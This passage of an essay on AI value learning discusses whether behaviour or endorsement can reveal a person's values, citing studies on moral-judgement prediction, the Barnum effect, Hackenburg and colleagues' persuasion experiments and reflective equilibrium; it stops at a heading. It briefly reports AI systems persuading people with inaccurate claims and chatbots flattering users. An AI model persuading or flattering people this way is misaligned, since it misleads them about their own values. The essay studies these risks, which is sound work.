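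Physics also has theories that make identical predictions, but there the ambiguity does no harm. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about this result, compares general relativity with a rival that agrees with it on all possible data. No evidence could change their relative probability, but this doesn't matter in practice because they make the same predictions. The ambiguity between AUTO-PSYCH's two explanations of coin-flip judgements is harmless for the same reason, but with Ana it matters which theory is right, because an assistant that accepted the mirror image of the pressured theory would help keep her at work. *Preferences as an instinctive stance* points out that we find out someone's preferences in order to satisfy them, which is a different aim from predicting their choices better.

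### Assumptions that would break the tie

People judge each other's values all the time, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions that they did not learn from observation. The two researchers call these normative assumptions and suggest building them into AI systems.

Some normative assumptions are uncontroversial. If people usually do better at getting what they want than they would by chance, we can rule out self-defeating Ana. If everyone values something, we can rule out habitual Ana. But these assumptions don't rule out loyal Ana or pressured Ana, the two theories that Ana's friends might seriously argue about. To choose between them, an AI system would need to assume either that staying late when colleagues ask is a lapse or that it is something Ana cares about.

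A wrong assumption about how people choose can make an AI system confidently mistaken about their values. One standard assumption in inverse reinforcement learning, called noisy rationality, is that people make random mistakes but make serious ones less often. The probability of an action a is proportional to exp(V(a)), where V(a) is its value to the person. Suppose a system with this assumption sees only Ana's ordinary evenings and compares two accounts of her values. Both give family a value of 3, but the first gives work 5 and the second gives it 1. The probability that she stays at work is 88% on the first account and 12% on the second, a likelihood ratio of about 7.4. After five late nights, the ratio is about 22,000. If Ana is in fact giving in to pressure, the system is now almost certain of a false account, because it has treated a systematic lapse as repeated evidence of what she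 wants.

Observing Ana on evenings without pressure would expose this mistake, because the learner would wrongly predict that she stays. But if the learner can let the value she places on staying depend on whether someone is asking her to, it can fit those evenings too, by switching to the theory that she is loyal.

Data other than choices might help, but we would still need an assumption to interpret them. Ana may say at the weekend that she regrets her late nights, and loyal Ana would have nothing to regret. But saying this is also something Ana does, so her complete policy already includes it. Loyal Ana might say it because she values sounding like a devoted parent, and habitual Ana might say it out of habit. Her statement is evidence of her values only if we assume that people who express regret usually mean it. This is much weaker than assuming that people are rational, and most people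 would accept it. However, as Armstrong and Mindermann note, people's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions, so an AI system would also need to know which report to trust.

Knowledge of human biases helps in a similar way. Psychologists have documented many, and an AI system could check whether Ana's late nights fit one of them. But an experiment shows only that people's choices depend on some factor, and someone has to judge that the factor should not matter before calling this a bias. Nobody would defend letting a social security number affect the price of chocolate. Other cases are more disputed. In a 1974 study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, Slovic and Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles. Some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one of the answers.

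Looking inside the person might help more. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand and calls instead of folding. She may want to win money, in which case she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, in which case she estimates her chance from his behaviour and calls if it is below a half. Bob seems confident, so her call fits both explanations. But the two explanations describe different programs, so someone who could read Alice's program would know what she wanted, as long as the variable named "chance of winning" really stood for that. Brains don't have named variables, so researchers would still have to work out what each part represents.

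Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions, together with enough data, will be enough to infer people's values. Their result gives anyone judging an AI system's theory of values a reason to ask for the theory's assumptions about how people act as well as its score, because the score can't show whether those assumptions are right.

### How well do current systems predict moral judgements?

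In practice nobody knows anyone's complete policy, and researchers are still trying to predict fairly simple moral judgements. In 2020, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths published scientific regret minimization, a method that Agrawal applied to the Moral Machine data. The method is useful while a theory still misses some predictable pattern in people's judgements, but it can't choose between theories that predict equally well.

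Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Morality is Contextual*, studied how the circumstances of an act change people's judgement of it. They wrote 300 short scenarios about six acts, including stealing, euthanasia and lying out of self-interest. Then 101 people each read a share of the scenarios and marked each act with blame, support or a neutral response. The researchers' system, COMETH, has three stages:

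1. A language model reduces each scenario to its core act.
2. For each act, COMETH groups the scenarios that received a similar mix of judgements.
3. A language model lists features that the scenarios in a group share, such as explicit consent. COMETH learns how much weight to give each feature, and uses the weights to assign new scenarios to groups.

COMETH's predictions matched the majority judgement in about 60% of scenarios. When the researchers asked the same language models directly for a judgement, the models matched the majority in about 30%, roughly what guessing among three answers would achieve. The comparison favours COMETH, because it had learned from these participants and the plain models had not. The 30% is also an average, and the largest plain model reached 44% to 46%. The held-out test was probably not fully independent, because Morlat and colleagues held out scenarios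 when they fitted the feature weights but seem to have formed the groups from judgements of all the scenarios.

A theory can also predict the majority's answer without explaining why other people disagreed. In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking towards his barn late at night. About 59% of participants supported the farmer, 18% blamed him and the rest were neutral. A prediction of "support" counts as correct, but a theory of what this group values would also have to account for the four in ten who gave another answer.

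COMETH's feature weights are closer to a theory than a forecast alone, since they show which circumstances matter. In euthanasia scenarios, for instance, explicit consent shifts judgments towards support. But that weight is consistent with people caring about consent because they value autonomy or because they fear doctors will abuse their power.

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz et al., 2025) introduces Centaur, a model meant to predict behaviour across psychology as a whole. AutoCog's builders used Centaur as a substitute for human participants. Its training data contain more than ten million decisions, including some about moral dilemmas, by over 60,000 people (Helmholtz Munich, *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*). Its reported accuracy is up to 64% (Live Science, *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*). Binz and colleagues present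 it as a tool for developing theories of cognition.

Critics of the Centaur model doubt both its predictions and their value for theory. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) argues that the model has a fundamental limitation in understanding instructions. *Centaur: A model without a theory* contends that nobody has tested the model severely. It adds that Centaur has none of the basic constraints of human cognition, so simple changes to an experiment or absurd instructions make its behaviour wildly implausible. It also argues that even a model that passed severe tests might offer little theoretical insight, because predicting behaviour is not the same as explaining it.

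Better experiments could settle whether Centaur behaves like a person, but they would not answer the objection about explanation. A model like Centaur could predict how Ana spends every evening and still contain no statement about what she values that anyone could accept or reject. It would therefore not be a theory of human values by the definition used here, though it could be useful for testing one.

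Forecasts are also most reliable in situations that resemble the training data. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of Spotify, which can predict whether someone will like a band they have never heard because it has data on what many other people listen to. Nobody has comparable data on new technologies or unprecedented catastrophes. He adds that the problem grows as an AI becomes more capable, because a system that can influence more outcomes needs to know how people would value more of them. To extend someone's values to a new case, a system has to work out which features of the old cases mattered to them.

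### When a value and a surface feature predict the same choices

Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, tested whether language models pick out the features that matter. In their example, a patient keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the treatment options, and these doctors all happen to specialise in family medicine. An AI assistant could conclude that she values having a say in her treatment, or that she likes family doctors. Both conclusions fit her past choices, but they lead to different recommendations when she needs a surgeon.

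To reproduce this situation, the researchers combined "deep values" with "shallow preferences". They took eleven values from two established lists, W. D. Ross's moral duties, such as not harming others, and Shalom Schwartz's basic human values, such as tradition. For the shallow preferences they used 20 pairs of opposites, such as formal and informal forms of address, which human raters had judged to be fairly superficial and neutral. Each test then went as follows:

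1. **Tie the two together.** A language model reads 5, 20 or 40 choices by an invented user. The user might always prefer an AI agent that avoids harm and speaks formally to one that promotes justice and speaks informally.
2. **Separate them.** The model then sees a new choice with the styles swapped, between an informal agent that avoids harm and a formal agent that promotes justice.
3. **Score the prediction.** The model predicts which agent the user would choose. The share of predictions that follow the value is the deep value generalization rate. A model that always followed the value would score 1, one that always followed the surface feature would score 0, and one that guessed would score 0.5.

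The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. The average rate over about 105,000 usable answers was 0.30, and every model scored significantly below 0.5. The rate was 0.31 with the fewest examples and 0.30 with 20 or 40, so more examples didn't help. Larger models did slightly worse overall than smaller ones. The results varied more by value. Models followed tradition in 51% of cases and universalism in 42%, and did worst on fidelity and self-improvement.

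The rate rose only to 0.33 when the researchers explicitly told models to generalise the deeper value, and it fell to 0.25 when they asked models to reason step by step. The models often mentioned the surface features in their written reasoning, which may have drawn more attention to those features.

Poorly written scenarios are unlikely to explain the low scores. When human participants learned which value the user preferred, they predicted the matching choice 91% of the time. When they learned which two combinations of value and feature the options represented, they matched each option to its combination correctly 98% of the time. Language models also did well when the researchers told them which values the options represented. Ashkinaze and colleagues infer that the models' difficulty lies in working out which value is behind a pattern of choices.

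Predicting from the surface feature is less clearly a mistake. The invented user exists only as a list of choices, and the list fits both explanations perfectly, so there is no fact about what the user would choose next. The researchers acknowledge that predicting the value-based choice isn't always reasonable, and describe the perfect overlap as a worst case. Their validation studies told people about the values in advance, so we don't know how people would do on the models' task. Even when explicitly told which kind of explanation to prefer, the models mostly used the other, and that result is harder to explain away. The newest models in the study date from April 2025, so current systems may do better.

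The benchmark shows that held-out data can prove little if it comes from the same source as the data used to build the theory. Suppose an AI system concluded that the user likes formal agents, and its builders tested this on further choices in which the formal agents were still the ones that avoided harm. The theory would score 100%, but so would the theory that the user cares about avoiding harm. Anyone who scores a theory of values should therefore check whether the test includes cases where the most plausible rival theories predict different choices.

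### Predicting a moral judgement and making one

Systems that predict moral judgements can present their predictions as verdicts. In 2021, Liwei Jiang and colleagues built Delphi, a language model trained on crowd workers' judgements of short descriptions of behaviour. Delphi classified killing a bear as wrong, but killing a bear to save your child as okay.

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, objected to the whole project. They argue that even if Delphi predicted held-out judgements very well, it would at best reproduce what a poll of the people who supplied the data would have found at the time. Where the source datasets recorded demographics, those people overwhelmingly identified as white and American. An accurate model might still be useful for describing what a population thinks, if it compared well with existing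 methods such as surveys. But Delphi outputs moral judgements, such as that an act is wrong, and Talat and colleagues hold that any system that does this prescribes norms, whatever its builders intended.

Talat and colleagues also reject the idea that averaging many opinions brings a model closer to the moral truth. In a contest to guess the weight of an ox, the average guess was very close to the real weight. The ox's weight could be checked on a scale, and they deny that moral questions have answers of this kind. Their example is prejudice against Roma people, which the majority holds in some parts of Europe. Discriminating against Roma people would still be wrong even if a model predicted this prejudice accurately.

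Delphi's builders called it a model of descriptive ethics and wrote that they were capturing people's judgements from the bottom up instead of modelling moral truths. Their website warned visitors not to use the outputs as advice for humans. Talat and colleagues replied that the Delphi paper also suggested using the model to reason about equity and inclusion, and that it called for a "moral textbook" for teaching machines, which a purely descriptive model would not need.

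Part of this dispute is about wording. If Delphi's output were "most of the people we asked would call this wrong", it would be a claim about those people that held-out judgements could support. The problem returns when a person or a machine acts on the prediction as if it settled what to do. People could misuse an accurate theory of human values in the same way.

### What a failed forecast rules out

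A failed forecast does not by itself show that a theory of someone's values is wrong, because the forecast also depends on a planner, meaning an account of how the person acts on those values. Suppose that, according to a theory, Ana puts family first and gives way only to pressure from others. On this theory, she should go home early on a Friday when nobody has asked her to stay, but she stays until eight. The theory is therefore wrong about her values, about how she acts on them, or about both. She may care less about her family than the theory implies, or she may care just as much and have stayed out of habit.

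Researchers can reasonably revise the planner if the revision leads to new forecasts. If habit kept Ana at her desk, she should go home on time once the building starts closing at six, and should still be leaving on time a few weeks after the rule ends. If she does, the revised theory gains some support. If she goes back to working until eight the day after the rule ends, and the researchers revise the planner again to explain it, the forecasts depend more on the planner and less on the values. Eventually the theory just predicts that Ana will do what she usually does, and "family" makes no difference. Researchers can check for this by replacing the values in a theory with different ones while keeping the planner fixed. If the forecasts don't change when "family" becomes "stamp collecting", their accuracy is no evidence that Ana values her family.

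Successful forecasts are similarly limited as evidence. If family-first Ana predicts the real Ana's evenings better than career-first Ana does, and both theories make the same assumptions about how she acts, her behaviour favours the family-first theory. But it doesn't favour that theory over a rival with different values and different assumptions about how she acts. Loyal Ana and pressured Ana predict the same evenings, and both pass the replacement check, because changing the values in either would change its forecasts. An obvious next step is to describe both to Ana and ask which one she recognises.

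## Does it count as success if people agree with what the AI says they value?

Suppose Ana reads the loyal and the pressured accounts of her late nights and says the pressured one is obviously right. Her endorsement is useful because she knows things about her reasons that nobody could learn by counting her late nights. But people also agree with false accounts of themselves, a tendency psychologists have measured since the 1940s.

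### Agreeing with a verdict, a theory or a method

Ana could endorse a single conclusion, such as that she would rather miss a deadline than her son's school play. She could endorse the whole theory. Or she could endorse the AI's method of finding out what people value, in which case she would probably accept its next conclusion too. A classroom experiment from 1949 measured all three kinds of agreement at once.

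For *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, Bertram Forer gave 39 psychology students a questionnaire about their hobbies, reading and ambitions. A week later he gave each student a personality sketch with their name on it. The sketches were otherwise identical, and Forer had taken most of the 13 statements in them from a newsstand astrology book. The sketch described the student as tending to be self-critical, and as sometimes outgoing and sometimes reserved. The students judged the statements, the sketch and the questionnaire before Forer revealed the trick.

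| What the students judged | Result |
|---|---|
| Single statements | They marked 10.2 of the 13 as true on average |
| The whole sketch, from 0 to 5 | 34 of 39 gave it 4 or 5 |
| The questionnaire as a way of revealing personality, from 0 to 5 | 38 of 39 gave it 4 or 5 |

The questionnaire had played no part in producing the sketch. Sixteen students gave the sketch a perfect score, although only two had marked every statement as true. Students who accepted more statements tended to rate the sketch higher, but the number they accepted had no significant relationship to their ratings of the questionnaire. One student accepted only 5 statements and gave the sketch a 2 but the questionnaire a 4. Forer concluded that overall ratings are more likely to mislead than judgements of specific statements. On this evidence, Ana's answers about particular verdicts are worth more than her opinion of the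 whole theory, and her opinion of the AI's method is worth very little.

The sketch worked because most of its statements were roughly true of nearly everyone. Psychologists now call this the Barnum effect. Forer pointed out that people differ more in the relative strength of their traits than in which traits they have, and the same is probably true of values. "You care about your family" is true of Ana on both theories, so her agreement doesn't help us choose between them. Her answer would help only if the claim were about what she puts first.

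Who agrees also matters. If 90% of a town approves of an account of the town's values, the account may still be wrong about the other 10%. Ana's sister might judge an account of Ana's values more impartially than Ana would, though she knows less about what Ana values. And if specialists approve of the AI's method, that doesn't mean they endorse its description of Ana.

### Are people the final authority on their own values?

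Some researchers who work on human oversight of AI argue that people are by definition the source of information about human values, because a value is human only if humans hold it. If no human would endorse an AI's decision, even in the best conditions for judging it, the decision doesn't accord with human values, however clever the AI is. They accept that people often misreport their values, for example when they are rushed or badly informed. So they propose that carefully chosen people deliberate on a series of questions, and that an AI turn the answers into a draft constitution, a written set of principles for an AI to follow. The people would then criticise the draft, and the AI could challenge criticisms that contradicted their earlier statements.

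A critic of this view agrees that human values come from people, but doubts that better conditions will make people's judgements reliable enough. People are inconsistent even in calm settings, and their conclusions depend on things like what they read first. There is also no neutral way to correct these judgements, because someone might regard snap judgements as an important part of being human. The critic wants an AI to learn a notion of values that is robust to human inconsistency and disagreement. The critic also argues that a committee of reviewers is a physical system, so an AI that could predict it accurately wouldn't need it to meet, and there would be no committee to manipulate. The researchers replied that they thought people would have to check whether the AI's predictions were accurate.

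I think the definitional argument establishes less than it seems to. A patient is the main source of information about her pain, but she can still be wrong about its cause. Similarly, the evidence for a theory of Ana's values has to come from Ana, but her agreement doesn't prove the theory right. The argument only rules out accounts that nobody would accept in ideal conditions, and it leaves those conditions unspecified. It doesn't show that every account people accept is correct. The critic's proposal also has a gap, since accurately predicting a committee's approval would only tell us what the committee would approve.

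### How easily people agree

People can defend a moral position that they rejected a few minutes earlier. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg asked 160 volunteers to rate their agreement with moral statements on a paper survey. They then used a conjuring trick to swap two of the statements for their opposites while leaving the ratings in place. Someone who had agreed that an action was wrong now seemed to have agreed that it was acceptable. The researchers asked the volunteers to read out and explain some of their answers. The volunteers missed most of the reversals, and 69% missed at least one of their two. About half argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once.

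The experiment shows that a fluent defence of a position is weak evidence that the person held it beforehand. If an AI told Ana that her earlier answers put family first, she could probably explain why, whatever those answers had been. The experiment doesn't show that people have no moral views, since some volunteers noticed the change, and others may have trusted what they saw on their own form.

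People may sometimes have no view to report. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) distinguish two problems in the ratings that developers use to train chatbots on human feedback. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but replies because they were asked. A constructed preference is an opinion that someone forms on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

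The researchers looked for cases where one person had rated the same material more than once. One rater gave the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot 10, 50 and 100 points out of 100 on three occasions. In another dataset, where people rated how harmful requests were, one rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. In about 17% of 281 comparisons between equivalent requests, the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

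These inconsistencies don't simply average out, because the less consistent raters tended to judge requests less harmful. Removing those raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests. However, about 71% of the ratings of equivalent requests were within 15 points of each other. This partly answers the critic of human judgement, because it suggests that people are consistent about many questions and that researchers can learn which ones by asking twice.

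A theory's author can also make it more convincing without making it more accurate. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the main ones, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. Conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes. AI systems moved people's ratings 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite debaters did, even though the debaters included four world champions, chose the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

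The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much information they supply. When the researchers limited an AI to human message length and speed, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. Conversations with more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. People's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate (correlation of 0.05).

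Policy proposals differ from accounts of oneself, and Ana may be harder to mislead about her family than about the railways. But she can't look up the answer either, and an AI that has talked with her for weeks could cite dozens of true details in support of a false conclusion. The problem would be worse if developers had trained the AI to win approval.

People may also defer to an AI on moral questions because its answers seem wise. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Danica Dillion and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which Americans rated advice from the language model GPT-4o and from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column. Participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. The study measured how good the advice seemed, and there was no answer key to show which was better.

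Even people who notice that an AI is flattering them may not mind. *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China* (2026) reports that seventeen of the users interviewed saw the chatbot adapting its readings to their tone and expectations and largely accepted this. Two of them welcomed it because it gave them confidence and eased their anxiety. *Divination by Prompt* (2026) found that many users posting on Chinese social media called similar readings highly accurate. It attributes this to the Barnum effect and confirmation bias, and adds that people are more likely to post about a striking success than a dull failure.

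### The psychoanalyst's version of the problem

Psychoanalysts faced this problem long before AI researchers did. An analyst suggests what a patient really wants, often to the patient's surprise, and then has to decide what the patient's reaction shows. In *Constructions in Analysis* (1937), Sigmund Freud argued that neither a yes nor a no was worth much by itself. He was responding to the complaint that analysts took agreement to mean the interpretation was right and dismissed disagreement as resistance. A patient might say yes to be agreeable or to avoid a more painful subject, and might say no because the interpretation was incomplete. Freud gave more weight to indirect confirmation, such as new memories that fitted the interpretation and extended it.

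The philosopher Jürgen Habermas gave the patient a much larger role in *Knowledge and Human Interests* (1968). He held that psychoanalysis aims at self-understanding, and that an interpretation of someone's life is confirmed only when she recognises herself in it and can use it to resume her own story. On this view, a patient's acceptance of an interpretation in this way comes close to being part of what makes it correct.

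Adolf Grünbaum, a philosopher of science, attacked this view in *The Foundations of Psychoanalysis* (1984). He argued that psychoanalytic interpretations make causal claims, for example that a repressed wish produced a symptom, and that patients have no special access to the causes of their own behaviour. He also argued that after months of analysis, a patient may agree because of what the analyst has led her to expect, and that even the new memories Freud relied on could come from the analyst's suggestions. Grünbaum therefore wanted evidence from outside the consulting room.

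Each philosopher is right about a different part of the theory about Ana. The claim that pressure from colleagues keeps her at work is about causes. She could be wrong about it in the way Grünbaum describes, and researchers could test it by removing the pressure. The claim that she would be letting herself down if she missed her son's childhood describes something closer to a commitment, and it's hard to see how it could be true if she sincerely and persistently denied it. Her agreement should therefore count for more on the second claim. Grünbaum's point about suggestion still applies there, because an AI that has spent a month asking Ana about her family may have influenced what she now says about it.

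In a more modest practice called member checking, qualitative researchers show participants their transcripts or findings and ask for comments. Yvonna Lincoln and Egon Guba, in *Naturalistic Inquiry* (1985), considered it the most important technique for making findings credible. Critics reply that participants may agree out of politeness, or may not recognise themselves in a summary of what many people said. Member checking works best for questions participants can answer from what they know, such as whether a researcher misunderstood a remark. It is less suited to confirming an explanation of their behaviour. Many researchers treat the comments as further data to interpret.

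### Adding a foil

In Forer's experiment, 87% of students gave a high rating to a generic personality sketch. Suppose 95% would have given a high rating to an accurate sketch of themselves. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95/0.87, or about 1.09, so a researcher who began with even odds that a sketch was accurate would be only 52% confident after a student agreed with it.

A foil is a plausible but false account shown alongside the proposed one. If people don't know which is which and find the two equally appealing, they will pick a wrong account over an equally wrong foil only about half the time. Suppose they pick the right account 80% of the time when it is there. Their picking the proposed account then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, which raises confidence in it from 50% to 62%. With a single foil, the ratio can't exceed 2, because people pick a wrong proposed account half the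 time by chance. With four foils, they pick it one time in five. If they still pick the right account 70% of the time, the ratio is 3.5 and confidence rises from 50% to 78%.

Psychologists have compared astrology with a standard personality questionnaire by showing people one genuine summary of themselves and one bogus summary, and asking which was theirs. People picked out their questionnaire profile more often than chance, but couldn't pick out their astrological summary. The Barnum effect appeared in people's accuracy ratings for both kinds of summary, so those ratings alone would have made astrology look much better than it is.

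Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, used foils to study what people think of an AI's account of their values. Twenty people in their twenties chatted with a friendly chatbot called Day over several weeks and filled in a standard 57-question survey that scores 19 values. A language model then answered questions on each person's behalf about topics such as wealth and community. Participants rated four versions of each answer from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6, without knowing how the model had produced them.

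| Basis for the AI's answer | Average rating, rescaled to 0–100% |
|---|---|
| The person's conversations with Day | 77% |
| The person's survey scores | 73% |
| Random values | 51% |
| The opposite of the person's values | 35% |

The 77% would be hard to interpret without the other rows. Answers based on random values scored 51%, and participants said some of them sounded nice or were general enough to suit anyone. One participant even gave a 6 to both the answer based on his conversations and the deliberately opposite one, because he saw no contradiction between them. But participants generally found the opposite answers easy to spot, which makes them a weak comparison. "Like me" ratings also depend on style as well as values, so an answer could score well by copying how someone writes.

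In a further blind test, participants compared a chart of their own survey scores with one the AI had inferred from their conversations. Fifteen of the 20 chose their survey chart. This result favors the survey, although survey answers are also self-reports. By the end, 13 of the 20 agreed that AI can understand human values.

Yun and colleagues separate perceived alignment from actual alignment. Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026) have since developed a 13-item questionnaire to measure perceived alignment, described in *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*. They tested it on 607 people and confirmed its structure on another 259. It gives researchers a consistent way to measure whether users feel a system understands and acts on their values, but a Barnum-style account, vague enough to fit almost anyone, could presumably score well on it too.

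The best foil depends on the claim under test. To see whether an AI has learned anything specific about Ana, researchers could mix her account with accounts it wrote for other people and ask her to pick out her own. Forer's sketch would fail this test, since all the accounts would be identical. But so would a true account of values that everyone shares, because Ana couldn't tell hers from her neighbour's. A theory of shared values has to be tested against a false theory of what everyone values. To choose between the two theories of Ana's late nights, researchers would have to use each as the other's foil, because her rejection of a third, absurd account wouldn't favour either.

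### Waiting, and letting someone else explain

Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted their participants five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who responded, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. If persuasion about one's own values fades similarly, asking Ana again after six months would remove much of the effect of a clever presentation, though perhaps not all of it, particularly if she kept talking to the same AI in the meantime.

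The second test should use new wording and shouldn't remind her of her first answer. Researchers also need to keep a record of that answer, because people can misremember what they said. Three weeks after Forer revealed the trick to his students, he asked them to write down from memory the ratings they had given. Half of the 16 students who had given the sketch a perfect score remembered giving it a lower one. If Ana later says that she never really accepted a theory, she may be misremembering in a way that protects her pride.

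If Ana's values change in the six months before she is asked again, a different answer would not show that the first one was false. She may also misread the question in the same way both times. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of some raters taking "helpful" to mean informative and others taking it to mean emotionally supportive. Each rater could answer the same way every time, so a researcher who only repeated the question would not discover the difference.

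The explanation that comes with a theory needs its own safeguards. In the study by Yun and colleagues, one participant had rated the importance of living in a secure and stable country 5 out of 6. The AI predicted a 2 and explained, in the first person, that he didn't really think about this. He read the explanation and said, "Wait, this one is really true." But the subject had never come up in his conversations with Day, so the AI had treated his silence as evidence that he didn't care. The researchers describe his reaction as automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much.

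If the AI proposes a theory, someone with no stake in it should write the explanation that Ana reads. The same writer should also explain the foil, without knowing which account came from the AI, and use about the same length and number of claims for both. The findings on persuasion suggest that a longer case with more claims can persuade people for that reason alone. Someone else should check the claims against the records, since Hackenburg and colleagues' participants were poor at spotting inaccurate ones.

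### Asking which values are wiser

Moral graph elicitation asks people to endorse values in a more structured way. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman proposed it in their 2024 paper on what human values are. *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, an earlier plan for the method, sets out three steps:

1. A participant reads a contentious message to a chatbot and discusses with a language model what the chatbot should consider when it replies. The model writes a short "values card", and the conversation continues until the participant is satisfied with it.
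2. The participant sees cards from other people and chooses the values that would be wise to consider.
3. The participant judges whether someone else's value is more comprehensive than their own, so that a chatbot could consider that value alone. These judgements link the cards into a graph.

The 2024 trial involved 500 Americans and three divisive topics, including advice about abortion. About 89% of participants felt that the process represented them well, and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if other participants didn't vote their value the wisest. These results are encouraging for a method that needs public acceptance, but they are weaker evidence that the cards are accurate. The first step ends when the participant approves the card, so almost every completed card will be approved, whether or not it is accurate.

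The language model also influences what people can endorse. According to the plan, if a participant begins with white supremacy, the model looks for a motivation that others can relate to, such as protecting one's community, until the participant agrees that it has captured the underlying value. This may be a good way to find common ground, but it assumes that such a motivation underlies the participant's view. The participant's agreement can't confirm that assumption, since the model keeps looking until they agree.

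The comparisons between cards are more informative, because participants see real alternatives and can prefer someone else's. But a participant who calls another value wiser is judging what is worth valuing, while a theory of human values is supposed to report what she values now. The plan also discusses counting votes along chains. If Alice thinks Betty's value is wiser than her own, and Betty thinks the same of Carla's, then Alice could count as supporting Carla's value. Alice may never have seen Carla's card, so this is a prediction of what she would endorse, which researchers could check by showing her the card.

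Edelman, Lowe, Klingefjord and others have since argued in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) for using explicit accounts of values in institutions as well as in AI systems. A foil would be easy to add to the elicitation. After the interview, participants could see their own card beside one the model wrote in a similar style from a different interview on the same topic, and say which was theirs.

### When people refuse

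People sometimes reject true accounts of their values, especially unflattering ones. Few people would enjoy reading that they value status more than their friends, for example. A rejection is therefore weaker evidence against an unflattering account than against a flattering one. The figures below are invented and assume that, before the person responds, the account is as likely to be right as wrong.

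| Account | Accept it if it is right | Accept it if it is wrong | Confidence after acceptance | Confidence after refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| Unflattering | 40% | 10% | 80% | 40% |

On these figures, people are 4 times as likely to accept an unflattering account when it is true as when it is false, but only 1.125 times as likely to accept a flattering one. If someone rejects the unflattering account, confidence in it falls a little, to 40%, because many people would reject it even if it were true. For Ana, the theory that she gives way to pressure may be the more flattering one, since it lets her say her family comes first and blame the office for her absence. If so, her choice of that theory is weaker evidence than if she had admitted, against her own interest, that she likes being needed at work.

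People's reasons for disagreeing with the AI are often more useful than the fact that they disagree. In Yun and colleagues' study, the AI gave one participant 6 out of 6 for wanting to avoid being shamed, because she had told Day that she was embarrassed to exist. She gave herself a 3 and explained that she didn't care much what others thought of her. The AI had confused a feeling about herself with a concern for her public image, and another participant found the same mistake in his results. A third laughed at the AI for inferring that he didn't care about wealth partly because he had enjoyed a cheap kebab. In other cases the participants had made the error. One realised, after seeing the AI's answers, that she had misread some survey questions.

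An AI system could also treat every disagreement as denial, as Freud's critics accused analysts of doing. Sometimes people are in denial, so researchers shouldn't forbid this explanation, but it should lead to a prediction that could fail. Suppose Ana rejects the claim that she likes being needed at work, and the AI answers that she can't admit it. It could then predict that she will volunteer for an urgent project even when her manager has privately told her that somebody else is free to take it. If she goes home instead, researchers should accept her rejection of the claim.

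## Must the theory survive people's own reflection?

When Ana denies that she likes being needed at work, she is going by what she knows and thinks today. In a year she might see it differently, and many philosophers would trust her later judgement more if she had spent the year learning and thinking. Under the criterion of reflective stability, which is based on this idea, an account of someone's values passes if that person would accept it after such reflection.

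Mathematicians call a value that an operation leaves unchanged a fixed point. Squaring leaves 1 unchanged, for example, but turns 3 into 9. Let v stand for a person's values, and R(v) for the values she has after some process of reflection R, such as a month of reading and discussion. Her values are stable under R if

R(v) = v

Values that stay the same after a weekend of discussion might change over ten years of study, so anyone who uses this criterion has to say which process of reflection they mean.

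### Reflective equilibrium

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described one such process in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), where he asked what justifies rules of inference. People change rules that lead to inferences they can't accept, and reject inferences that break rules they don't want to change. John Rawls applied the method to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He called its end state reflective equilibrium, in which someone has adjusted their general principles and their judgements about cases until they fit together.

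Suppose Ana believes she should never let down people who rely on her. She also believes it would be wrong to miss her son's school play for a routine meeting, but her colleagues are relying on her to be at the meeting. She could narrow the principle to emergencies, or decide missing the play would be acceptable. Then she tries her revised views on another case. She is in equilibrium when no further case or principle gives her a reason to change anything, so her values are a fixed point of the process.

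In a narrow equilibrium, Ana only has to fit her considered moral judgements to her moral principles. In a wide equilibrium, which Norman Daniels described in a 1979 paper, both must also cohere with relevant background theories, scientific and philosophical. Ana would then have to consider research on how children cope with absent parents and philosophers' arguments about what people owe their families. This makes a wide equilibrium harder to reach and a stronger test.

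Philosophers disagree about what an equilibrium represents. Rawls argued that principles in ideal reflective equilibrium describe a sense of justice that people already have, so on his view reflection could describe it wrongly. Kai Nielsen held that people use the method to create a coherent set of moral beliefs, not to discover a hidden structure. If he is right, there was no earlier fact for the result to get wrong. Surviving reflection is therefore an evidential criterion on Rawls's view and a constitutive one on Nielsen's.

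### Coherent extrapolated volition

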